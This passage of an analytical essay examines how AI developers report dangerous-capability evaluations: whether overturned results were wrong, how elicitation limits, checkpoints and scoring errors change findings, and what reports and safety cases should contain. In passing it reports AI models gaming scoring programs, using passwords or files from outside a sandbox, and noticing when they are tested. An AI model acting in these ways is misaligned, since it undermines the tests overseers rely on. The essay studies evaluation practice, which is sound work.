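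The other well-documented case came from a change in scoring method. In 2025 Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that take a skilled person several hours each. DeepMind used five of the seven problems because the other two required internet access. A good human solution scores 1. DeepMind first reported an average of about 0.15 for the model. In the 9 May 2025 version of the model card, Google corrected this to 0.73 and explained that it had recalculated the result using the methodology of METR, which created RE-Bench. The first figure reflected a typical single attempt, while METR's method scores the best of several.

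Both figures can be accurate because they measure different things. A company that wanted to automate its research could run the model many times and keep the best result, at least on problems where the best result is easy to identify. For that purpose, 0.73 is the more relevant figure. But the corrected card still described the model as achieving roughly 10–30% of human expert performance on average. It also still based an inability argument on the model's poor median score, concluding that the model probably couldn't automate or greatly speed up any significant part of AI research. Google needed to explain why the median was the right figure for that argument.

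Again, the correction did not by itself show that the model was dangerous. Google kept its conclusion that the model was below the capability levels at which it would require stronger protections, and RE-Bench covers only some of the skills that AI research needs. Google also compares its results with "alert thresholds", which it sets well below those levels to leave a margin for improvement. This margin can allow for a moderate error in elicitation, but hardly for one that turns 0.05 into 1.00.

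A footnote in the same card describes a less clear-cut reversal. The older Gemini 1.5 Pro had become significantly better at Google's hacking challenges since Google first published the model's results. Google attributed this to both better scaffolding and further training, which changes the weights, so the footnote doesn't show how much the original test had missed and how much the model had learned since.

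We can't estimate the missing detection rate from these cases. People have more reason to publish a rerun that overturns a result than one that changes nothing, so a collection of famous reversals would make negative results look less reliable than they are. To estimate the rate, someone would have to pick negative results at random, rerun them with the best available tools and publish every outcome. Even then, the reruns would find only the abilities those tools could bring out.

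## If a later test overturns a report, was the report wrong?

The outside team gets the model to solve 15 of the 20 tasks. Whether the developer's first report was wrong depends on what the developer wrote and why the result changed. "Low risk" is too vague to check, so suppose the developer had been more specific about what 0 of 20 meant.

### Three ways to report the same result

If the developer wrote "the model cannot hack", the sentence was false. The weights already had the ability when the report was written, and one good demonstration refutes a claim like this.

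"We found no evidence that the model can hack" is still true after the outside team's result, because it describes only the developer's search. A developer could truthfully write it after spending an afternoon on a single prompt. The usual problem is that readers take it as a sign that the ability is absent, without knowing how hard anyone looked. But the sentence would be false if another team at the company had already got the model to solve similar tasks.

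"We think it is 5% likely that the model can hack" is harder to prove wrong. Things with a probability of 5% happen one time in 20, so a later test showing that the model can hack doesn't contradict the sentence. The developer may still have been wrong to publish that number. Its evidence may have supported 20%, or it may have believed 20% and published 5%.

We can ask separately whether a statement was true, whether the evidence available at the time justified it, and whether it was honest. If a developer writes "the model cannot hack" after an afternoon's testing and happens to be right, the statement is true but unjustified. If three teams test the model for months and still miss the ability, the same statement is false but may be justified. A developer that hides a worrying result because it thinks the result was a fluke is being dishonest, even if it is right about the fluke.

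### Why the result changed

A later test can contradict an earlier one for four main reasons. Evaluators may elicit more capability from the same weights using methods that already existed at the time of the first test. Someone may have built new tools since then or fine-tuned the model. The developer may have released a new version. Or a test or its scoring may have contained an error. The table shows what each reading implies about an earlier statement that the model's risk was low.

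| Reason for the reversal | Epistemic reading | Objective reading | Two-level reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation with existing methods | Wrong if a reasonable inquiry would have used those methods, otherwise right | Wrong, because the risk was already high | The chance was already high, and only the credences change |
| New tools or fine-tuning | Right when written, if the developer allowed for likely improvements | Right if attackers could not yet use the ability, though the risk has since risen | The chance and the credences both rise |
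| New version of the model | The new result doesn't count against it | The new result doesn't count against it | The old estimate stands, and the new version needs its own |
| Error in the test or scoring | Wrong if the developer's own records supported a different figure | Right or wrong by luck, since the error didn't affect the risk | The chance stays the same, but the credences rested on a false input |

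The weights in the invented case never changed, so the outside team tested the same version as the developer. If the team's tools were free to download on the day of the first report, the risk was already high that day, and the team elicited more from the model than the developer had.

If the team built its tools later, the developer has a better defence on the objective reading, because nobody could have used them on the day of the report. But its estimate of 2 in 10,000 covered the following year, and someone might well build better tools in that time, so part of the danger was there from the start. To defend the estimate, the developer has to show that it made a reasonable allowance for such tools, not just that they appeared in month four.

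A scoring error is a different case because it could make the original result false. Suppose the model submitted correct flags, but the developer's marking script rejected them all because of a stray space at the end. Then the model had solved tasks during the developer's own test, and "0 of 20" was false. The analyst who trusted the script may have reasoned well from what they knew, but the company had the successes in its logs.

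### The same weights with a bigger budget

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded a clear case of better elicitation. In the tests behind *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per hacking task, tokens being the small chunks of text that language models read and write. Under this cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks. When AISI removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

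GPT-5.5 didn't reliably solve the sixth task under the cap, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the model couldn't do so at all. AISI didn't draw that conclusion. It warned that the cap and its simple scaffold understate what models can do, and explained that it keeps them so it can compare models over time.

The budget can matter even more in longer exercises. AISI found that no model could complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that performance rose with the computing budget and didn't level off at any budget tested. A failure in such an exercise is therefore always a failure at a particular budget, and an attacker may use a larger one.

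### Two checkpoints with one name

A change to a model is easy to miss when its name stays the same. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described tests of an Anthropic model on The Last Ones, a 32-step task that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. With 100 million tokens per attempt, the model completed the task in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. It failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

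In May, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights). This checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

The May result didn't prove AISI wrong on any of the three readings, because the two sets of results concern different weights. This is true even if the April result is taken to mean that Mythos Preview can't complete Cooling Tower. AISI had also pointed out that the model got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so the failure didn't necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

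But readers could easily apply the April figures to the wrong model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early tests used an internal checkpoint, while the version Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April was much stronger. Epoch AI attributes AISI's May results to that stronger version. If so, the April figures were accurate for the model AISI had tested but too low for the one Anthropic's partners were already using.

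The rise from 3 to 6 successes in 10 attempts is also weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six of those nine by chance about 18% of the time. The successes on Cooling Tower and the other benchmarks that Epoch AI collected make a real improvement much more likely, but the original 3 of 10 was too imprecise an estimate for 6 of 10 to contradict it.

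### A mistake in the calculation

METR's correction of March 2026 involved no new tests at all. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. It gives the model about 230 tasks and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR meant to choose the values of *h* and *β* that best fitted the results, but its software also penalised large values of *β*, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so its curve reaches 50% near the longest ones, where there are few tasks to constrain it. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which gives a longer time horizon.

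METR (2026) explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that fixing the mistake cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is now 11 hours 59 minutes. Aigazine, a news site, had reported METR's original estimate as about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from six hours to nearly 98 hours.

The error had made models look more capable, and so more dangerous, than the data supported. On the epistemic reading, the 14.5-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was wrong, because METR already had all the evidence it needed for the lower figure. On the objective reading, it is harder to say, because nobody knows the model's true time horizon, if it has one, and the old figure could by luck be closer to it.

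METR's interval held up much better than its point estimate. Twelve hours is well within the range of six to 98 hours, so anyone who had relied on the interval had little to revise. In January, before the correction, a lead author on METR's original study complained in a note on METR's website that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

The new figure may be revised too. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. A rough adjustment for errors in the estimated task lengths, using all the tasks, gives 7 hours 38 minutes. METR published these alternatives itself and listed the correction in the public update log of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so there is little reason to doubt METR's honesty.

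### What NASA could have known

The Space Shuttle gives a rare chance to compare early risk estimates with what engineers learned later. NASA flew it from 1981 to 2011 and lost two crews, on Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Near the end of the programme, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights, to calculate what the risk had been at important points since the first launch. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, but it fell almost tenfold over the whole programme.

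*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives Hamlin's estimate of the risk on the first Shuttle flight as 1 in 12. An earlier newspaper report, summarised in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), put it at 1 in 9, and at 1 in 10 for the flights up to and including Challenger's last. According to the newspaper report, managers at the time had thought the risk was 1 in 100,000, and engineers had thought it was closer to 1 in 100. John Shannon, the Shuttle programme manager, told the newspaper that NASA now understood what the real risk had been, "But there was no way to know at the time."

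Shannon used both readings. His "real risk" is objective, but his defence of the earlier estimates depends on what people knew. That defence can be checked because Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the risk without what was learned from the two accidents. They found that just before Challenger's last flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have given at the time. If the actual risk was 1 in 10, a careful assessor would have estimated about 1 in 50.

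That assessor would have been wrong about the chance but justified by the evidence. The managers' figure was too low by a factor of 10,000, and only a factor of five was due to knowledge that nobody had yet. The remaining factor of 2,000 came from not using what NASA knew or could have worked out. One early analysis had reached 1 in 35, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) blames the accident partly on NASA's resistance to this kind of risk analysis. A NASA official quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* gave the agency's old estimate as 1 in 10,000, which would still leave a factor of 200 that missing knowledge doesn't explain.

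The Shuttle's risk also changed without anyone intending it. In the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon when applying foam to the external fuel tank, to comply with a workplace-safety directive. More debris then struck the orbiter, and Benjamin and colleagues report that the risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%. On the objective reading, an estimate that was accurate the year before would have become too low, even though nobody had learned anything new.

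But 1 in 12 is also an estimate. Kaplan and Garrick would probably call it the perceived risk of someone who knows much more than the managers did.

### Judging a report by how things turned out

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. The Los Angeles Times article *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice* describes how people first credited the Shuttle's successful flights to NASA's invincibility, then talked after Challenger as if the failure had been inevitable. But with a risk of 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of 24 successful flights in a row is about 12%, so NASA had been lucky, though not astonishingly so.

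Readers can easily make the same mistake with evaluation reports. A developer may test a dangerous model thoroughly and still have its report overturned very publicly, while a developer that barely tests a harmless model will never face a reversal.

The outcome is still evidence about the test. Of the 300 able models in the earlier comparison, the test with a 60% detection rate missed 120 and the test with a 90% rate missed 30. Suppose that half of all developers use each test on similar sets of models, and that outsiders eventually catch every miss. Then 80% of the reversals would involve the weaker test. A reversal is therefore a reason to suspect the developer, but people should also look at what the developer did, because one reversal in five would involve the better test.

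### One reversal and a long record

A single reversal can't refute a probability of 5%, but it can count heavily against a very small one. If the Shuttle managers had been right about 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing a vehicle in the first 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000. With the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, it would have been 22%. Anyone who had taken both figures seriously should have more or less abandoned the managers' figure after the Challenger disaster.

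A developer's 5% estimate can be tested only over many reports. Suppose the developer gives this figure after every negative result, but 15% of the models turn out to have the ability, roughly the share that remains after the weaker test. After 20 reports, about three would have been reversed, but a developer whose 5% was accurate would have at least three reversals about 7.5% of the time. After 100 reports, about 15 would have been reversed, and an accurate developer would have at least that many in only about one in 7,000 such records.

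The calculation assumes that outsiders catch every capable model, which they won't. It also assumes that the reversals are independent, but 15 reports that fail for the same reason are closer to one mistake than to 15. One new tool can overturn many reports at once, as Naptime might have done if several companies had relied on Meta's prompt.

Forecasts of a quantity can be checked in a similar way. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) revisits a median forecast that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. The author made the forecast when the record was about five hours, and thought it too low only a month later. Half of a good forecaster's medians should be too low, so one such miss doesn't show that the forecast was badly made. Repeated misses in the same direction, which the title's "again" implies, are more worrying because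 they suggest a bias.

### Does either reading judge developers unfairly?

Under the epistemic reading, a developer can defend a failed report by saying that it was right given what the developer knew. This defence wouldn't have worked for METR's 14.5 hours or for the Shuttle managers, because their own evidence pointed to different figures. But if only the analyst's sincere opinion counted, it would work for a developer that started by assuming a one in a million chance that its model could hack and then hardly tested it. The complaint that the reading excuses every failed report is fair against that version, but much weaker if the developer must answer for what a reasonable inquiry would have found.

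The objective reading can make a careful developer's statement false, but this doesn't justify the opposite complaint, that careful developers are condemned along with careless ones. A doctor who orders the right test and gets a false negative may tell a patient something false without having done anything wrong. However, if people punish developers for every false statement, whether through the law or bad publicity, developers will have a good reason to write only "we found no evidence", which a later test can almost never contradict.

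Another problem with the objective reading is that a careless report can count as correct. If a developer tries one prompt and announces that its model is low-risk, the announcement is true if the model happens to be harmless. So even people who think risk is a property of the system have to ask whether the evidence justified the report when they decide which developers to trust.

On the two-level reading, the developer in the invented case can accept that the chance of an attack was 1 in 100 and still defend having been only 2% sure that the model could hack. But that 2% depended on the developer's belief that its tools would reveal the ability 95 times in 100, and the reversal is evidence against that belief. Suppose the developer had instead considered detection rates of 60% and 95% equally likely. After learning that its tools missed the ability in this model, it should be about 89% sure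 that the rate is 60%. If it then uses the same tools to test another model, which it again thinks is 30% likely to be able to hack, a result of 0 of 20 should lower that probability to about 13%.

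## How should a result that may be overturned be reported?

Much of the argument over the developer's first report comes from the words "low risk", which left readers to guess what the developer had tested and how sure it was. Real developers face the same problem whenever they release a model, and they tend to use a few stock phrases: they found "no evidence of" a capability, they "cannot rule out" that the model has it, they are adding safeguards "as a precaution", the model has "not reached the threshold", or its risk is "low".

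### What the usual phrases claim

What a developer claims with each phrase depends on the reading:

| Phrase | Epistemic reading | Objective reading | Two-level reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No evidence of" | The search did not raise the developer's probability | Nothing about the size of the risk | The search did not raise the credence in a large chance |
| "Cannot rule out" | The developer's probability is too high to ignore | The risk may be high or low | The credence in a large chance is too high to ignore |
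| "As a precaution" | The developer is acting on a probability, without being convinced | The safeguards may turn out to be unnecessary | The safeguards would lower the chance if it is large |
| "Threshold not reached" | The developer thinks the model lacks the ability | The model lacks the ability | The developer is fairly sure that the model lacks the ability |
| "Low risk" | Serious harm is improbable given the developer's evidence | Serious harm is improbable, whatever anyone knows | The chance is probably low, or its average is |

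The choice of phrase also affects who bears the uncertainty that remains after testing. The weaker test from the earlier comparison detects the hacking ability in 60% of the models that have it. After a negative result, the developer estimates a 14.6% chance that its model can hack. It could truthfully write either "we found no evidence that the model can hack" or "we cannot rule out that the model can hack". Developers tend to write "no evidence" when they plan to release a model without extra safeguards, which leaves the public to bear the uncertainty. When they plan to add safeguards, they tend to write "cannot rule out", and they and their customers pay for protection they may not need.

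Who should bear the burden of proof depends on the stakes. Suppose that releasing a model that can hack without safeguards would cost society 100 times as much as the safeguards, and that the safeguards would prevent the damage. They are then worth having if the probability that the model can hack is above 1%. If that probability is 14.6%, "we found no evidence" would be a poor reason to go without them.

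"Threshold not reached" can mean that a score fell below a line or that the model lacks the capability the line stands for. Readers can check the score, but they have to take the conclusion about capability on trust unless the developer explains it. "Low risk" requires even more trust, because readers also have to guess what the developer considers low. "As a precaution" describes a decision, not a finding, so a later test showing that the model lacks the capability doesn't mean the developer was wrong to take the precaution.

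### Acting before the evidence is in

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against theft of the model's weights and against its use to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protections when a model reaches a dangerous-capability threshold or when Anthropic hasn't yet shown that the model is far enough below it. Opus 4 had done clearly better on the key evaluations than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. It said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

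This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer and can be applied without deciding whether Opus 4 was objectively dangerous. On the epistemic reading, the risk was high enough to justify protection partly because nobody knew whether the model was dangerous. On the objective reading, Anthropic reported what it had failed to show and made no claim about the size of the risk.

OpenAI used the same words about its model GPT-6 Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), writing that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls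 and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

On 1 September, after 25 days of further testing, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Under expert supervision, it also broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

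The later result did not overturn the August statement, and a finding that Astra fell short of the threshold wouldn't have either, because it would still have been true that on 7 August OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra met it. Readers learn little from such a hard-to-refute statement alone, and most of the information was in the pauses and controls that OpenAI announced with it. Readers also can't tell from the two posts how much of the change was in OpenAI's knowledge and how much was in the model, because OpenAI was still developing Astra in August and gave no version number.

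A designation can also depend on judgement when the result is positive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Irregular, an outside security firm, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In OpenAI's own browser test, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. OpenAI had good reason to rely on its own success, but because it also published Irregular's result, readers can see that the finding depends on the set-up and on what counts as "hardened".

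### When "low" changes its meaning

The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) uses several of the stock phrases. Anthropic saw "no indication" that the model could develop novel offensive cyber capabilities and had "not found evidence" of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way for users to get past the safeguards). Anthropic still kept a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks.

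Anthropic was more informative about biological and chemical weapons. It treated Opus 5.5 as able to help make known weapons but not novel ones. It explained that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from its earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for novel weapons. Readers can infer that a model without those weaknesses would change the conclusion.

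In the same summary, Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Earlier in the year, in a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had called the risk "very low but not negligible". In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, it still described the alignment risk of its most capable general-access model as very low. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic said it had changed the label because its own uncertainty had increased.

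On the epistemic reading, this is a good reason to report a higher risk. When a chance is close to zero, new doubts about it can push the estimate up much further than down. Suppose a developer was certain that the chance of a disaster was 1 in 10,000, but is now 90% sure of that and 10% sure that it is 1 in 100. Its overall estimate of the chance of disaster has risen from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, even though it still thinks the lower chance is much more likely. But a reader who takes risk to be a property of the system would conclude that Anthropic's models had become more dangerous. Anthropic could have prevented this misunderstanding by stating whether it thought the chance itself had risen.

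A developer can also keep calling a risk "low" while the evidence changes. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes Anthropic's next release, which came out in November. Anthropic ran the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. But it also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic said made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic again called the risk low, even though the score had improved and there was less reason to trust it.

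### One test, several scores

Some results depend on a judgement that no further testing would settle. In 2026 METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the model's cheating: 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours. A model that tricks the scoring program hasn't shown that it can do the programming task, so counting that attempt as a success would overstate its programming ability. But counting it as an ordinary failure would hide a skill at finding such tricks, which an attacker might value.

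The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. If METR had published only one figure, it would have chosen for its readers, who might need a different one. Someone worried about automated research may want to leave out the cheating, while someone worried about loss of control may care more about how often it happened.

OpenAI disclosed a similar choice in its biology tests of Astra. The model refuses some questions because OpenAI trained it to, and an evaluator has to decide how to count the refusals. On one set of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% if refusals counted as wrong (the raw score) and 90% if they counted as right (the adjusted score). The threshold was 80%, so the scoring rule determined whether Astra exceeded it. Across four such tests, Astra exceeded the threshold on two with the raw scores and on three with the adjusted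 ones. OpenAI published both sets of scores, relied on the higher one and treated Astra as having High biological capability as a precaution. It noted that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound, but elsewhere in the card it describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do. Both can be right, because the adjusted score is an upper bound on how Astra would have done on these questions with the same elicitation and no refusals. The model might do better with better elicitation.

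### From the score to the conclusion

Critics of the reports that developers published in 2025 made the more basic complaint that developers gave their scores and announced that the model was safe enough without explaining why the scores supported this or which scores would have changed their minds. Readers need to know why a developer still considers a model safe when it beats human experts on most of the developer's biology tests.

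*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examines the biological evaluations of eight AI companies. In one trial, Anthropic measured how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic had set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline, or 125%. Ho and Berg couldn't tell from the published description whether scores above 100% were possible. If they weren't, no result could have crossed the threshold, and a score below it would have been no evidence of safety.

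Ho and Berg also found that public question-and-answer tests are informative mainly when a model does badly, because the tests omit factors such as hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. So the evaluations didn't provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they didn't rule it out either. For that reason, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3.

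Developers have since conceded or fixed some of these problems. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore committed to publishing a separate report on sabotage risk for its more capable models. In the Astra card, OpenAI gives a threshold for each biology test and explains where it came from. For several tests, the threshold is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For tests of more advanced biological design, OpenAI admits that setting a threshold is difficult and that it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Readers who think these thresholds are wrong can dispute the stated basis for them.

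The complaint has continued, though. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November card, agrees that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the threshold for novel biological weapons but asks what higher number would have reached it. It strongly disputes Anthropic's conclusion about AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic had supported its conclusion partly with internal measures that showed no sustained doubling of the pace. METR's estimate of 1.9 is just below a doubling, but its range extends well above that. The estimate concerned a different internal model with similar capabilities, so it doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5.2. It does show how much "threshold not reached" can leave out when the range of uncertainty includes the threshold.

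### What a report should contain

Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed studies of AI hiring tools and found that 21 of 28 sets of results were single figures with no measure of how much they might vary. They propose a standard one-page "AI Risk Report Card" that covers the activity, the possible consequence, its severity, the randomness in the results, the gaps in knowledge and an overall risk level.

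Wilson and colleagues tried the card on a language model that ranks job applicants. By one common standard of discrimination, the model treated Black and white men unequally in about 55% of cases, and by another it did so in about 21%. The card usefully describes the disagreement about standards as a gap in knowledge. But its last line is "very high risk", which combines moderate harm with high uncertainty. Like "low risk", this label doesn't tell readers whether the problem is in the system or in what people know about it. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the card helps anyone.

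For a dangerous-capability evaluation, a good report needs at least seven items. A developer who accepts a given reading can't properly state its claim, or keep it up to date, without those marked "yes":

| Item | Epistemic | Objective | Two-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the system, its safeguards and its setting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elicitation effort: people, time, tools, attempts, fine-tuning | Yes | No | Yes |
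| Assumptions | Yes | Only those about the setting | Yes |
| A range, with the reasons for its width | No | No | Yes |
| Strength of knowledge, the quality of the background knowledge | Yes | No | Yes |
| Findings that would change the conclusion | Yes, new evidence | Yes, changes in the system or setting | Yes, both |
| Dated revisions | Yes, when evidence changes | Yes, when the risk changes or someone finds an error | Yes, with the two kinds kept apart |

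The objective reading requires the fewest items because a statement about the world can be true even if no one reports the evidence for it. But readers need that evidence to decide whether to believe the statement, so a developer should publish all seven items whichever reading it prefers.

Developers' documents already include parts of this list. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, grades its claims from "very unlikely" to "likely" and names ways it could be wrong, such as models noticing tests more often than Anthropic believes. Readers may still interpret verbal grades differently, with one taking "somewhat unlikely" to mean 40% and another 20%. OpenAI opens the Astra card with a dated list of changes. Six days after publication, it added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and on 22 September it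 corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test. Anthropic has started to publish accounts between system cards of what its models do in testing and internal use, such as *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

### "Low risk", rewritten

In the invented case, the developer could have replaced "low risk" with a short statement. The dates and details of the test here are also invented:

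> On 2 March we tested version 1.0 of the model without safeguards or fine-tuning. It had a web browser and a code interpreter, made one attempt at each of 20 hacking tasks, and solved none. We think it is 2% to 18% likely that attackers could get this version to do serious hacking within a year, down from 30% before the test. The estimate is 2% if our tools would reveal the ability 95 times in 100, and 18% if they would reveal it 50 times in 100. If the model has the ability, we guess that the chance of a damaging attack on a water company is 1 in 100 per year, which makes the overall chance 2 to 18 in 10,000. No accident record supports this guess. Our knowledge is weak because only one team ran the test and nobody has measured how often its tools miss an ability. If anyone gets these weights to solve any of the 20 tasks, we will withdraw this estimate and restrict access. We will test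 again by 2 June with the best tools we can find.

Readers who disagree with the starting figure of 30% can use their own. Starting at 60%, for example, gives a range of 7% to 43%.

When the outside team solves 15 of the 20 tasks in July, the account of the March test is still true, and the range of 2% to 18% was a reasonable summary of weak evidence. The developer would then add a dated revision stating that the same weights can hack, that its estimate for the unprotected model is now 100 in 10,000, and that it has restricted access. It should also state when the outside team's tools became available, because that date determines whether the danger had grown since March or only the developer's knowledge of it.

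Even with the better report, the developer could still have released the model, because a risk of 18 in 10,000 is below the 50 in 10,000 allowed by the policy in the earlier example. But readers would have known how weak the evidence was, and the developer would already have committed itself to a response. If the outside team's tools were public by June, the promised retest might have found the ability a month before the outside team did.

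### What fuller reports cost

A report full of qualifications can contain little information. OpenAI's warning that its evaluations are a lower bound is correct, but it applies to any capability test, so readers learn nothing specific about Astra from it. A developer could also protect itself by publishing a range too wide for any later result to contradict. One test of a qualification is whether the developer would have written something different about a model it had tested more thoroughly. The range of 2% to 18% passes this test, because a developer that had measured its detection rate could have given a narrower range.

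Candour can also put a developer at a disadvantage. A company that publishes "up to 18%" looks worse than a competitor that writes "low risk", and perhaps worse than one that publishes nothing. For four of the eight companies they covered, Ho and Berg knew of no published information on whether the company had done biological evaluations. They also point out that developers have an incentive to test too little or underreport what they find, which voluntary reporting doesn't remove.

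Details may also help attackers. OpenAI did not name the products that Astra broke into or explain how the attacks worked, because other people's systems might still be vulnerable. It also left its detailed scenarios for biological attacks out of the card but showed them to selected outside experts. In October Anthropic did not name the organisations whose systems its models had misused, partly because those organisations asked it not to.

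These reasons are sensible, but they justify only some of what developers leave out. Ho and Berg accept that the trade-off is difficult, but note that developers also omit harmless facts, such as the range of possible scores in the Opus 4 trial. Publishing most of the seven items would pose little danger. A developer can publish the version, the range, the thresholds and the dates, and describe its elicitation by the number of hours, attempts and tokens without printing the prompts. It can show the rest to named outside reviewers and let them state publicly whether the summary is fair. Secrecy is also harder to justify for a negative result than for a positive one, because prompts that failed to bring out a dangerous ability are of little use to an attacker.

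## What must a safety case establish on each reading?

Most AI safety cases are arguments for some version of the claim that "deployment poses no unacceptable risk". Suppose, as in the earlier example, the developer of the hacking model accepts a risk of up to 50 in 10,000 per year of a damaging attack on a water company. On the objective reading, the developer has to establish that the chance of an attack is within that limit, while on the epistemic reading it has to establish that its evidence supports a probability within that limit.

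The objective claim is harder to establish. After the model solved 0 of 20 tasks, the developer put the probability of an attack at 2 in 10,000, and the panel, which trusted the developer's tools less, put it at 18 in 10,000. Both estimates are well below the threshold of 50 in 10,000, so the epistemic claim holds on either one. But the actual chance of an attack is zero if the model can't hack and 100 in 10,000 if it can. The objective claim is therefore true only if the model can't hack, and the developer is about 98% sure of that, compared with about 82% for the panel.

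On the two-level reading, a safety case should report both the average and the credence that the chance is below the limit, because one can be reassuring when the other isn't. Another developer might be 95% sure that the chance of an attack is zero and 5% sure that it is 1 in 5. It would be 95% confident that the risk is acceptable, but its overall probability of an attack would be 100 in 10,000, twice the limit.

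### Confidence in a claim about probability

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how confident anyone could be in the claims in Goemans and colleagues' inability template. They used Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases.

A probability inside a claim differs from confidence in the argument for that claim. Suppose a weather forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow. If 1 in 20 such forecasts has been wrong, the forecaster can add that they are 95% confident in this one. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is, and it would still be a separate figure if the forecast itself were a probability, such as a 70% chance of sun.

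A developer can often choose between making a stronger safety claim and having more confidence in a weaker one. It can claim with modest confidence that its model poses no cyber risk at all, or with more confidence that the probability of a very costly attack is below some percentage. A reader needs to see both the claim and the confidence to tell how safe the developer thinks the model is.

Barrett and colleagues are less clear about what confidence refers to. They follow Bloomfield and Rushby in calling it the degree of belief in the top claim, but they also explain zero confidence differently, as no probability that the argument adequately supports the claim. A reviewer could believe the claim and still reject the argument on the objective reading, but this is hardly possible on the epistemic reading, because there the claim is about what the evidence supports.

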